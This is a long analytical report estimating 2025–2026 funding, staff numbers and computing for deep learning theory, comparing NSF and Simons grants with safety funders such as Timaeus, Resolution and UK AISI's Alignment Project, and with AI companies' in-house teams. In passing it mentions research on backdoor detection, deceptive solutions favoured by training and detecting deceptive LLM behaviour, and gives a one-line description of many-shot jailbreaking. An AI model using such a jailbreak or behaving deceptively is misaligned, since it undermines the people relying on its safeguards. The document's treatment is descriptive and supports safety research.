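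Existing grants were also cancelled. According to the blog of Granted AI, a commercial site for grant seekers, the Department of Government Efficiency terminated 1,752 NSF grants worth $1.4 billion in April and May 2025. These figures need confirmation.

### What the changes do to the estimate

The two estimation methods now give different results for 2026. Multiplying a nearly flat budget by a fixed share gives an estimate close to that for 2025, but adding up awards gives a lower one because fewer awards are active.

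The size of the fall depends on how long grants last. If a typical grant runs for three years, those active at the end of fiscal 2026 began in fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026. The article's 46% drop implies that NSF made about 11,300 new grants a year from 2021 to 2024. Compared with three years at that rate, the number still running is

(11,300 + 8,400 + 6,100) / (3 × 11,300) ≈ 0.76

or 24% lower. Another year of 6,100 new grants would widen the gap to 39% in fiscal 2027, as the last large group of awards expires. The calculation ignores terminated grants, which would deepen the fall. It also ignores NSF's move toward larger and longer awards, which would soften the fall in dollars.

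Applying the 24% drop to the whole $20.7 million gives about $16 million, which is probably too low because other agencies supply part of the money and NSF's awards are getting larger. A range of $16 million to $21 million is reasonable for 2026 if theory's share is 1%.

On August 17, 2026, NSF released 12 funding notices that together offer more than $1.5 billion for foundational research. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that researchers may request up to five years of support and that NSF will use some of the notices to test different ways of reviewing and funding research.

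Very little of this is likely to be additional money for theory. The University of Kentucky tells its researchers that several of the notices update existing core programs to match NSF's reorganization, so the notices partly fund ordinary grants already in the estimate. At 5% of the two directorates' AI money, theory receives about 0.23% of NSF's whole budget. Even if all $1.5 billion were new, the same fraction of it would be only $3.4 million, or $0.7 million a year for five-year awards and $1.1 million a year for three-year awards.

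## What safety funders spend on the science of deep learning

Safety funders spent roughly $1.6 million to $5.2 million on the science of deep learning in 2025. In 2026 their annual rate of spending rose to between $6.8 million and $41 million, and about $19 million is a reasonable working figure. Most of the increase comes from one grant of up to $160 million to Resolution. That grant also accounts for most of the uncertainty, because the announcement omits its length and the share that will go to learning theory.

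Safety funders mostly give general support to organizations that do several kinds of work, so their totals depend on an assumption about what share of each grant goes to the science of deep learning. The mainstream estimate for general research budgets depends on a similar assumption. Figures in this section use the broad scope unless labeled strict.

### Timaeus from 2023 to 2025

Timaeus has the most complete public funding record of any group in this area, partly because it raised money on Manifund, a website that lists every donation to a project. The group applied singular learning theory to alignment. This branch of statistics studies models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. Researchers use it to measure how much the parameters can vary around a trained solution before the loss rises, and to predict from this which solutions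 training will favor.

The first $144,650 came from eight donations in 2023, including one of $100,000. It paid for a scoping project to check the theory's predictions in small networks, including transformers that were forming induction heads. Hoogland (2026), who was Timaeus's executive director, called the project a major success and said the next priority was connecting the work directly to alignment.

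Timaeus then asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 and received $80,680, or 12%. Two donations made up $80,000 of that. The request covered four projects:

- The first was a way to tell whether a model has understood a benchmark or memorized it. The team never published this work, but some of its ideas went into a later paper that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) funded.
- The second was a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Timaeus did not build one, though other researchers later succeeded with a closely related method.
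- A study of whether training's preference for simple solutions could favor deceptive ones became a position paper and a continuing line of research.
- Timaeus dropped the fourth project, on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of bad behavior until the model copies them.

Hoogland attributes what Timaeus left undone partly to the funding shortfall and partly to shifting research priorities.

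The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supported Timaeus in three consecutive years. The fund bases its grants on outside evaluators' estimates of how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $426,000 for Timaeus in the second half of 2023, on top of $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn also backed. The same announcement lists $20,000 for the organizers of a summit on singular learning theory and $50,900 for a separate project on how structure develops in networks during training.

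Timaeus received $343,000 in the next round, all of it recommended by the main panel's six evaluators, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000 for Timaeus, but $206,000 of that was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

The largest funding came from Open Philanthropy, which directs most of the giving of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In January 2025 it recommended two grants to Timaeus, totaling $1,557,000, for operating expenses. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) says the purpose is to understand how training data and architecture determine the way a model generalizes, with alignment as a possible application. This work is deep learning theory, and the stated reason for funding it is safety.

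| Year | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Manifund donors | $144,650 |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants | $455,400 |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 |
| 2024–2025 | Manifund donors | $80,680 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $276,000 |
| | Total | $2,856,730 |

The total falls to about $2.65 million if Timaeus never claimed the matching pledge. The total excludes UK AISI's support, which has no published amount. The published funding averaged about $950,000 a year over three years, less than half of what one of the NSF–Simons collaborations could spend.

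### The Resolution grant

In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a nonprofit it had helped start, originally called Sequent. Resolution's only funder for now is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which granted it a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base includes a small budget for shared infrastructure and grants to outside alignment researchers. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

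The base alone is about 38 times the total of the table above. Resolution's maximum is 58% of the largest grant that its funder, Coefficient Giving, has announced. That grant was $276 million for malaria bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with the charity evaluator GiveWell.

The announcement does not give the funding period, and the same funder's earlier grants varied too much in length to indicate it. A 2022 grant to the Alignment Research Center covered two years, and an $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2021 covered five. A $1,650,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin in 2025 covered three, according to Longterm Wiki, which copies the funder's records.

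Staffing costs offer a rough check. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally last updated in January 2025, puts the full cost of an employee at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $600,000 a year. At that rate, 60 people would cost $36 million a year, and the base would last three years. The money would last longer if Resolution hired gradually and spent less per person, which is likely because it is new and its pay, though above nonprofit norms, will not match the equity that AI companies offer. Heavy spending on computing would use the money up sooner.

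The share that goes to deep learning science is just as uncertain. Resolution lists five research areas it is excited about:

- Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly, for instance by having two systems debate in front of a judge.
- Learning theory includes singular learning theory, other deep learning theory and computational mechanics, which studies the hidden structure a system has to track in order to predict a sequence.
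- Heuristic arguments are attempts to work out from a network's internals what it knows, or how likely it is to produce a rare output.
- Game theory covers the design of incentives and the theory of agents.
- Personas are simple patterns underlying a model's behavior, which researchers follow both across training and within a single text.

If the five areas received equal amounts, learning theory would get 20%, which is a fair figure for the strict scope. Heuristic arguments and personas each belong partly to the science of deep learning, and counting half of each brings the broad share to 40%. The founders' backgrounds are a poor guide to spending because Resolution intends to hire dozens more people, but they would suggest a share as high as 57%, since four of the seven came from Timaeus. The areas may also change, since Resolution says the final set depends on which research directors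 join.

The table spreads the grant over two, three and four years. In the last two columns, the lower figure uses only the base and the higher one uses the full $160 million.

| Assumed length | Base per year | Full grant per year | Strict scope, 20% | Broad scope, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $54.0 million | $80.0 million | $10.8–16.0 million | $21.6–32.0 million |
| Three years | $36.0 million | $53.3 million | $7.2–10.7 million | $14.4–21.3 million |
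| Four years | $27.0 million | $40.0 million | $5.4–8.0 million | $10.8–16.0 million |

The working figure below is $14.4 million a year, which is 40% of the base grant spread over three years. It excludes the conditional $52 million because Resolution has not yet met the conditions.

### The Alignment Research Center and Simplex

Resolution describes two other theory-focused nonprofits, the Alignment Research Center and Simplex, as scaling up. Much less information is public about their funding than about Timaeus's.

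The Alignment Research Center started the work on heuristic arguments. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,250,000 in general support over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. That is $625,000 a year until late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $197,000 in 2024. The center was still working in 2025, and a researcher writing on its site called its theoretical progress that year the fastest since 2022. These records include no later grant, so its 2025 income is a guess. The low total counts half of the $197,000. The high total counts all of it and assumes that Open Philanthropy renewed its support at the old rate, which gives $822,000.

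Simplex applies computational mechanics to neural networks. Its funding appeal on Manifund proposes, for example, that a language model learns from its prompt by gradually working out which of several hidden processes produced the text. This is close to the center of deep learning theory, so all of Simplex's funding is counted here. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $74,000 in 2024, and a 2023 Lightspeed grant of $75,500 for "Shai Interpretability Research" probably went to Adam Shai, who now co-leads Simplex. The Astera Institute's page *Adam Shai* lists him under one of the institute's own programs, so Astera may well provide far more than these grants, but the page gives no amount.

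Growth in a safety funder's budget does not necessarily mean more money for deep learning theory. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $19.01 million in funding, of which Timaeus, Simplex and the Alignment Research Center together received 3.2%. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million, but Timaeus was the only one of the three on the published list, with 0.8%.

### The Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences

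UK AISI's Alignment Project is the largest safety-side grant competition that clearly includes learning theory. The government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, includes learning theory and information theory among the fields the program is meant to draw on. The program opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more partners then brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Resolution gives the program's size as £30 million.

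More than 800 applicants from 42 countries entered the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Dividing £27 million by 60 gives £450,000 per project, but that is an upper limit on the average because the institute plans further rounds.

The announcement describes three of the projects. One is a system that checks the reliability of its own information, and another applies the economics of incentives to AI oversight. Only the third, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is deep learning science. It concerns the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. With today's optimizers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach. The Stanford team will test an optimizer whose results follow a known probability distribution and examine whether that predictability can be used to steer training toward aligned solutions.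 Ganguli also directs the Simons Foundation's physics collaboration, so mainstream and safety funders both fund closely related work by the same scientist.

One project in three would be a share of 33%, but UK AISI chose the three to illustrate the program's range. The 60 projects also include cognitive science, economics and other mathematics, so 20% seems a better working share, with 10% as the low end. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, £27 million is $35.1 million:

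Low: $35.1 million / 4 years × 10% ≈ $0.9 million a year

Working: $35.1 million / 3 years × 20% ≈ $2.3 million a year

High: $35.1 million / 2 years × 33% ≈ $5.9 million a year

The lengths here are also assumptions. The 2025 total excludes this money because the program was still choosing its first projects for most of that year.

Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, started a $10 million program of foundational AI safety research in 2025 with 27 projects. If 10% to 20% of that money goes to deep learning science over two to three years, the annual amount is about $0.3 million to $1 million.

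The foundation's 2026 call on interpretability falls outside the broad scope because it funds methods that monitor or edit a finished model. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, it offers $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behavior in large language models. An earlier Schmidt award of $92,364 to an Ohio State researcher, for making language models safer at the time of use, would fall outside the scope for the same reason.

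### Annual totals for 2025 and 2026

The table adds these items in millions of dollars. It counts Survival and Flourishing Fund grants in the year after the fund announced them. The low total spreads the Open Philanthropy grants to Timaeus over two years, while the high total counts them in one year.

| Recipient or program | 2025 low | 2025 high | 2026 low | 2026 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | 1.1 | 1.9 | – | – |
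| Resolution | – | – | 5.4 | 32.0 |
| Alignment Project | – | – | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Alignment Research Center | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Simplex | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| EleutherAI | – | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| Allowance for unpublished amounts | – | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 41.2 |

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, received $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy for interpretability research in November 2023. The high totals count half of this grant, spread over three years. The allowance for UK AISI's support of Timaeus and Astera's support of Simplex is a guess. Timaeus has no entry for 2026 because its work continues inside Resolution. The 2026 totals reuse the 2025 figures for the Alignment Research Center and Simplex, which may be too low if both organizations are growing.

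For 2025 the midpoint of the range is $3.4 million. For 2026 a midpoint would give too much weight to the least likely case, in which Resolution meets every condition and spends the whole $160 million in two years. The working figure uses the middle assumptions for the two largest items and the midpoint for the rest:

$14.4 million + $2.3 million + $1.9 million ≈ $19 million a year

That is more than five times the 2025 figure, and Resolution accounts for 77% of it. The other items come to $4.3 million, only modestly above the 2025 figure.

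For the strict scope, Resolution's share falls from 40% to 20%. There is no equally specific information for the smaller items, but halving them too gives about $1.7 million for 2025 and $9 million for 2026.

These are annual rates. Actual spending in 2026 will be lower because Resolution was founded partway through the year. If the grant pays for six months of work in 2026 at the working rate, the total for that year is about $11 million. The annual rate is the better basis for comparison because it shows how much each side spends once its current awards are under way.

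The table omits some related grants. The University of Texas grant supports Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Complexity may be relevant to neural networks, but counting the whole grant would add $550,000 a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1,014,000 in 2025, of which $994,000 was a matching pledge, for Principles of Intelligence, a group that draws on biology and the social sciences. Another $140,000 went to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which works on the mathematics of learning agents in general. Including all these grants would raise the 2026 working figure by less than a tenth.

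### How much of AI safety philanthropy this is

Estimates of total AI safety giving come from adding up funders' grant records, and they differ mainly in what they include. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019, the second from Open Philanthropy's grants database. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving says a lack of both talent and strategic clarity held back its early grants.

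The *Overview* makes its own estimate of safety funding from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the other main funds. It counts only work meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, which excludes research on privacy, fairness or effects on jobs. Open Philanthropy supplies much of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, so the *Overview* subtracts that amount from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting it twice. For 2023 it gives about $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, or roughly $80 million in all. The main series understates total safety funding because it leaves out smaller funds, individual donors, academic grants and the AI companies' own teams.

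The same approach gives a far larger total for 2025, about $540 million. Coefficient Giving's published grants for AI safety were about $400 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $35 million, some of it for other causes such as biosecurity. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million, Schmidt Sciences $10 million and donors on Manifund $6 million. The total excludes Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, and it may count some money twice because these funders also give through one another.

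Part of the increase from $80 million comes from a wider definition, since the 2025 count includes policy work, training programs and public communication as well as research. But most of the increase is probably real, because Coefficient Giving's total alone is several times what Open Philanthropy gave in 2023.

These totals also count a grant in full in the year a funder awards it, whereas the table above spreads each grant over its life. Mixing the two methods would make deep learning science look smaller than it is. Counted in full, the 2025 awards to Timaeus ($1.8 million) and the Schmidt program's assumed share ($1 million to $2 million) come to between 0.5% and 0.7% of the $540 million.

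For 2026, the full-value equivalent is 40% of Resolution's grant, or $43 million for the base and $64 million with the conditional part. Forecasts of that year's AI safety giving, based on announced plans and extrapolation from the first half of the year, total about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $1 billion and Longview for about $350 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million and to announce its recommendations in the fall. On these forecasts, Resolution's deep learning science would be 2.4% to 3.6% of all AI safety philanthropy. That share has risen several-fold in a year, but at least 96% of the money still goes to other work, even if smaller programs add a little.

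### Money that has not arrived

The $1.8 billion includes about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation gave nothing for AI safety in 2025. It has since announced $130 million in grants and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The $250 million is an outside guess at how much of that will go to AI resilience, a category that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Deep learning theory would compete with all of these for that money. If theory received 1% of the $250 million, the foundation would add $2.5 million, a little more than the working figure for the Alignment Project.

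Anthropic's shareholders are an even less certain source. Resolution expects that an Anthropic stock market listing could release a large amount of philanthropic money, presumably because employees and early investors could then sell shares and donate the proceeds. Nobody has publicly estimated how much of this money would go to deep learning science, and neither annual total includes any of it.

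Resolution itself hopes to draw on such money by raising larger sums from several funders once it has shown that AI systems can speed up alignment theory and related experiments. According to its launch post, it is preparing to raise at least ten times its initial goal of $100–150 million. If it raised $1 billion for five years and kept a 40% share for deep learning science, it would spend $80 million a year on that science, more than four times the 2026 working figure for all safety funders.

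## Researcher numbers and the AI companies' own teams

A doctoral student costs a university a fraction of what an AI company pays a researcher, so mainstream and safety-motivated funding compare differently in people than in dollars. People are counted here in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person working full time for a year. If 1% of US federal spending on AI research went to deep learning theory in 2025, mainstream grants paid for about 170 FTEs. Safety funders paid for perhaps 14 to 25 FTEs that year in the broader science of deep learning. The AI companies' own safety teams probably had about 34 FTEs on that work in 2026, though the estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

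### Names on grants, staff lists and authors

Analysts can count researchers by the names on grants, the staff lists of organizations or the authors of papers. None of these counts measures full-time equivalents (FTEs) directly.

Grant records name the investigators, who are mostly professors. They teach, sit on committees and run several projects at once, so counting each as a full-time researcher overstates the effort. A simple count would also include anyone with two grants twice, such as Jason Lee of Berkeley, who has two NSF awards. The records usually omit the students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) who do much of the work.

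Staff lists are a good measure of research effort at a small nonprofit with one purpose. In larger organizations they overstate it, because some employees run operations or study something else. They also leave out people who do the same research at a university without calling it AI safety. Outsiders often get the numbers wrong, too. A 2025 count of the field listed 10 full-time equivalents at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of the center's researchers put its technical staff at about 18.

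Author counts include people regardless of who pays them, but someone who ran one experiment counts the same as someone who spent the whole year on the paper. They also miss work that companies keep private, and authors are not always employees. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a post by three authors under the heading of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in outside researchers for a limited time. Counting all three as Anthropic staff could overstate the size of its interpretability team.

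### Safety researchers outside the companies

The 2025 count covers the whole AI safety field. Its author used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, visited their websites and estimated how many FTEs at each worked on safety. The total was about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022, 300 of them technical.

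Technical FTEs grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. The author's 2022 model predicted 484 for 2025, well below the 620 in the newer data. Part of the difference may come from a more thorough search for organizations.

The table groups the organizations still active in 2025 by the count's own categories. Its rows add up to 624, four more than the published total.

| Category | FTEs in 2025 |
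|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Thirteen smaller categories | 110 |

The miscellaneous category is too high by at least 10 FTEs, because the list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 and once with 40. Other errors make the total too low. Readers pointed out that it omits Chinese research institutes and academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organization.

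No category corresponds to the science of deep learning, so an estimate has to start from individual organizations. Timaeus had 8 FTEs, the Alignment Research Center 4 and Simplex 2, or 14 in total. EleutherAI and the university interpretability groups of David Bau and Max Tegmark had another 22. Counting half of those 22 brings the broad-scope figure to 25.

The range of 14 to 25 people is consistent with safety funding. Safety funders spent roughly $3.4 million on the science of deep learning in 2025, which comes to $243,000 per person for 14 people and $136,000 for 25. Both are plausible costs for small nonprofits and university groups.

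An annual review of technical AI safety gives an independent estimate of 10 to 50 FTEs for *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, which covers research on how structures form inside a network during training. The review's editors used only public information, and they warn that they are not specialists in most of the subjects they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry. A fivefold range is reasonable under those conditions, but it is too wide to show whether the field is growing.

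The entry also lists 12 publications, which allow a rough author count. They have 36 different authors. Daniel Murfet appears on four and Jesse Hoogland on three, but everyone else appears once. Murfet, Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden worked at Timaeus, so it is fair to count them as full-time. The result then depends on how much time the other 33 spent on this research:

At one-fifth of their time: 3 + 33 × 0.2 ≈ 10 FTEs

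At half of their time: 3 + 33 × 0.5 ≈ 20 FTEs

Counting each author as a full-time researcher would give 36, which is certainly too high because several of the papers come from university groups with many other projects. For example, Jacob Steinhardt co-authored a paper on what learning dynamics reveal about generalization, but the 2025 count lists his group of 9 FTEs under miscellaneous research.

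Resolution, which absorbed Timaeus in 2026, will change these numbers most. It plans to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. If 40% of them work on the science of deep learning, the same share assumed for its grant, that would be 16 to 32 people. At the 20% used for the strict scope, it would be 8 to 16.

Those people cannot simply be added to the 14 to 25 of 2025. Timaeus's 8 are already in that figure, and Resolution's other founders were already working on alignment at UK AISI. Taking the middle of Resolution's target, 60 staff, and adding the other groups gives

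60 × 40% + 4 + 2 = 30 FTEs

or 41 with half of EleutherAI and the two university groups. That is the likely size of the safety side around 2028 if Resolution hires as planned and the other organizations stay as they were.

Hiring may be the harder part of the plan. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams already limits how much funders can give, and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. Its hires would increase the total number of safety researchers only if they came from outside the field, such as from mathematics departments, rather than from other safety groups.

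Resolution also doesn't plan to hire early-career researchers who would need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers and have asked for ideas on creating positions like postdocs. Some of its output may come from AI agents, which FTE counts leave out.

### What mainstream grants buy

The Simons Foundation's collaboration on the physics of learning illustrates why investigators are not FTEs. The foundation's announcement names 17 members, while *Four Johns Hopkins scholars selected for Simons Foundation collaborations* (2025), from the university's OneNeuro initiative, refers to 22 co-investigators. The foundation and Johns Hopkins may be counting different roles, or the collaboration may have grown. The Johns Hopkins article, from September 2025, describes its scientists as recently selected, so the four-year collaboration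 is almost certainly running in 2026.

The foundation's maximum of $2 million a year comes to $118,000 for each of 17 investigators or $91,000 for each of 22. According to OneNeuro, Simons collaboration grants support doctoral students and postdocs and pay for travel and meetings. A student or postdoc costs a US university roughly $150,000 a year including overheads. That is an assumption, and the true cost varies widely between institutions. At that price, $2 million would support at most 13 junior researchers:

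$2 million / $150,000 ≈ 13 FTEs

If the investigators also gave the project a tenth of their time, they would add about two FTEs, for a total of 15. The announcement lists about as many names, but most of the 15 would be students and postdocs it doesn't list.

The investigators have other commitments, and most of them probably hold other grants. Counting names would also put two of them, Surya Ganguli and Eva Silverstein, on both the mainstream and safety-motivated sides because of their Alignment Project grant.

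The same cost per person converts all mainstream money into FTEs. At a 1% share, federal agencies spent $23.6 million on deep learning theory in fiscal 2025, counting both labeled programs and ordinary grants. The Simons collaboration brings the total to $25.6 million:

$25.6 million / $150,000 ≈ 170 FTEs

The share and the cost per person are both uncertain, so the table gives approximate FTEs for three values of each. Every row includes the Simons money.

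| Theory's share of dedicated federal AI research | Annual funding | At $120,000 per FTE | At $150,000 per FTE | At $200,000 per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $13.8 million | 110 | 90 | 70 |
| 1% | $25.6 million | 210 | 170 | 130 |
| 2% | $49.1 million | 410 | 330 | 250 |

The drop in new NSF grants would lower these figures for 2026. At a 1% share, the lower estimate for unlabeled funding is $16 million. Adding the low labeled total of $4.8 million gives $20.8 million, or about 140 FTEs.

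The table excludes researchers with European, British or Canadian funding. It also excludes theory work that professors do on their university salaries, which would be 20 FTEs in the earlier example of 100 professors.

### Checking the money against authorship

Counting the authors of theory papers would test the mainstream estimate without any assumption about budgets. The calculation is

F = N × a × t

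where N is the number of papers on deep learning theory published in a year, a is the number of different authors per paper, and t is the average share of a year that each author spends on the subject. The 12 publications in the safety review have three different authors per paper, which is a reasonable first value for a.

The obvious places to look are specialist meetings such as the Conference on Learning Theory. They cover all of machine learning theory, much of which has nothing to do with neural networks. In a hypothetical year in which these meetings published 200 papers and a quarter dealt with neural networks, N would be 50. If the authors gave the subject a quarter of their time on average, then

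F = 50 × 3 × 0.25 ≈ 38 FTEs

That is less than a quarter of the 170 FTEs estimated from funding. Both estimates could be right, because theorists also publish at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and in statistics and physics journals. Matching 170 FTEs would take about 227 papers a year across all these venues, or 680 different authors.

If a full count found only 100 papers, the authorship estimate would be 75 FTEs. Then either the 1% share would be too high, or each author must spend more than half the year on theory. A count of 500 papers would not prove that US funding was higher, because many of the authors would work in other countries or at AI companies. The best test would be to count only papers that acknowledge a US federal or Simons grant.

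The value of t matters as much as the number of papers. A doctoral student may spend the whole year on one theory paper, while the professor supervising it spends a few weeks. If half of the authors were students working full-time and the rest gave a tenth of their time, t would be 0.55, and the 50 specialist papers would represent 83 FTEs instead of 38.

### What the AI companies have disclosed

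No AI company appears to have published what it spends on the science of deep learning for safety. Anthropic has disclosed the most relevant financial information, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before a stock market listing, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people it affects. That duty does not set a budget for any kind of research.

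The filing does allow an estimate of what an employee costs. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in its most recent quarter and had about 5,300 employees. About $1.1 billion of that was stock. The annual cost per employee is therefore

With stock: $1.711 billion × 4 / 5,300 ≈ $1.29 million

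Without stock: $0.611 billion × 4 / 5,300 ≈ $461,000

The cost without stock covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Both figures are averages over all employees, including sales and administrative staff, and researchers probably cost more than the average. The older estimate of $600,000 for an employee at OpenAI or Anthropic lies between the two figures.

Anthropic's research pages list several teams that work on safety. The Interpretability team studies how language models work internally, the Alignment team works on keeping future models helpful, honest and harmless, and the Frontier Red Team studies cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Only the Interpretability team's mission is close to the science of deep learning.

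AI companies disclose more about the money they give to others, such as their contributions to UK AISI's Alignment Project, than about their in-house spending. Those contributions are already counted in the safety funders' total, so they do not belong in an estimate of in-house spending.

### Estimating the companies' teams

Estimated in-house spending is the number of people on the safety teams, times the share of their work that counts as deep learning science, times the cost per person.

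In the 2025 count, Anthropic has 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, for a total of 90. These numbers are probably too low. Anthropic's 40 covers only interpretability, although the company also has the other safety teams named above. Anthropic's workforce is also five times what it was at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026), a French article on the filing. *Research Manager, Interpretability*, an Anthropic recruitment notice, describes the team as actively growing.

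The safety teams may not have grown as fast as the company, since most of its new employees may work on products and sales. Anthropic's early employees came mostly from the AI safety community, but three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The low estimate assumes that the four companies' teams have not grown since 2025, the working estimate assumes that they have grown by half, and the high estimate assumes that they have doubled.

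It is harder to judge how much of the teams' work falls within the broad scope. Anthropic's interpretability team has published research on how a language model represents emotion concepts, which bears on how networks represent things in general. The team has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Anthropic presents such methods as a way to detect unsafe or dishonest behavior, which is outside the broad scope. If half of the Anthropic team's work and a tenth of the other companies' work are within scope, the total for the 2025 teams is 25 of 90 FTEs, or 28%.

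The working estimate rounds this down to 25%. The low estimate uses 15%, which corresponds to about a quarter of the Anthropic team's work and very little of the other teams' work. The high estimate uses 50% for every team, which is generous to the companies. Applying Anthropic's cost per employee to all four is another simplification.

| | Low | Working | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs on the four companies' safety teams | 90 | 135 | 180 |
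| Share on the science of deep learning | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| FTEs on the science of deep learning | 14 | 34 | 90 |
| Annual cost without stock | $6 million | $16 million | $41 million |
| Annual cost with stock | $17 million | $44 million | $116 million |

The working estimate is therefore $16 million to $44 million a year, depending on whether stock is included. The figure without stock is more comparable to university grants, which pay salaries in cash. The figure with stock is closer to what the companies' shareholders give up to keep these researchers. Even the highest number in the table is less than 2% of what Anthropic alone spends on personnel in a year, at its most recent quarterly rate.

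Very little of this would count under the strict scope, because the companies' published interpretability work is mostly experimental. If a tenth of the 34 FTEs were doing mathematical theory, the strict-scope figure would be about three people and $1.6 million to $4.4 million a year.

The estimate also depends on excluding the teams that train models to behave well, which the annual review puts at more than 500 FTEs across the industry. These teams can adjust a model's behavior by optimizing its outputs without knowing why the method works. Including all 500 would multiply the working number of FTEs by about 16, and most of the total would then be product development.

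Stock pay makes the dollar figures unstable. Anthropic grants employees restricted stock units, which become shares only when certain conditions are met, and one condition was the public listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains that Anthropic had therefore recorded no expense for them by the end of June 2026. The French article on the filing puts the charge at $8.2 billion on the day of the listing, with another $24.1 billion over about the next two years. Spread evenly over 5,300 employees, the $24.1 billion comes to roughly $2.3 million per person per year. Including it would raise the cost of the 34 working FTEs by about $77 million a year for the same amount of research.

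The estimates also omit computing costs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its personnel costs, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That money pays for both running Claude for customers and developing new models, and safety researchers use an unknown share of it.

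## Computing power on each side

Nobody can currently give a ratio of computing power between mainstream and safety-motivated research on deep learning theory. Operators of public computers do not record how much computing time theorists use, and safety funders do not separate computing costs from salaries. The cost of a single experiment is easier to estimate. A study of training dynamics in small language models costs roughly $330 to $870 in computing, so employing most researchers on either side costs far more than the machines they use.

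### What the research runs on

Neural networks train mainly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs running for three hours use 24 GPU-hours.

Theorists who prove theorems need little computing. Many check a result by training a small network on one GPU. The grokking experiment was also this small, though it ran for about a million training steps. If one GPU runs 100 steps a second, that takes about 2.8 hours.

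Studies of training dynamics need more computing power because researchers train the same network many times, with different data or different random starting parameters. They also save copies of the network during training and measure each one to find out when the network changed.

Since 2026, some groups have also budgeted for language-model usage, which providers sell by the token. Resolution argues that the best AI systems can now make nontrivial progress on theory, and that theory offers more ways to check an answer against the truth than research that only tries to raise a test score. The clearest example is a mathematical proof, which software can check if it is written in a formal language.

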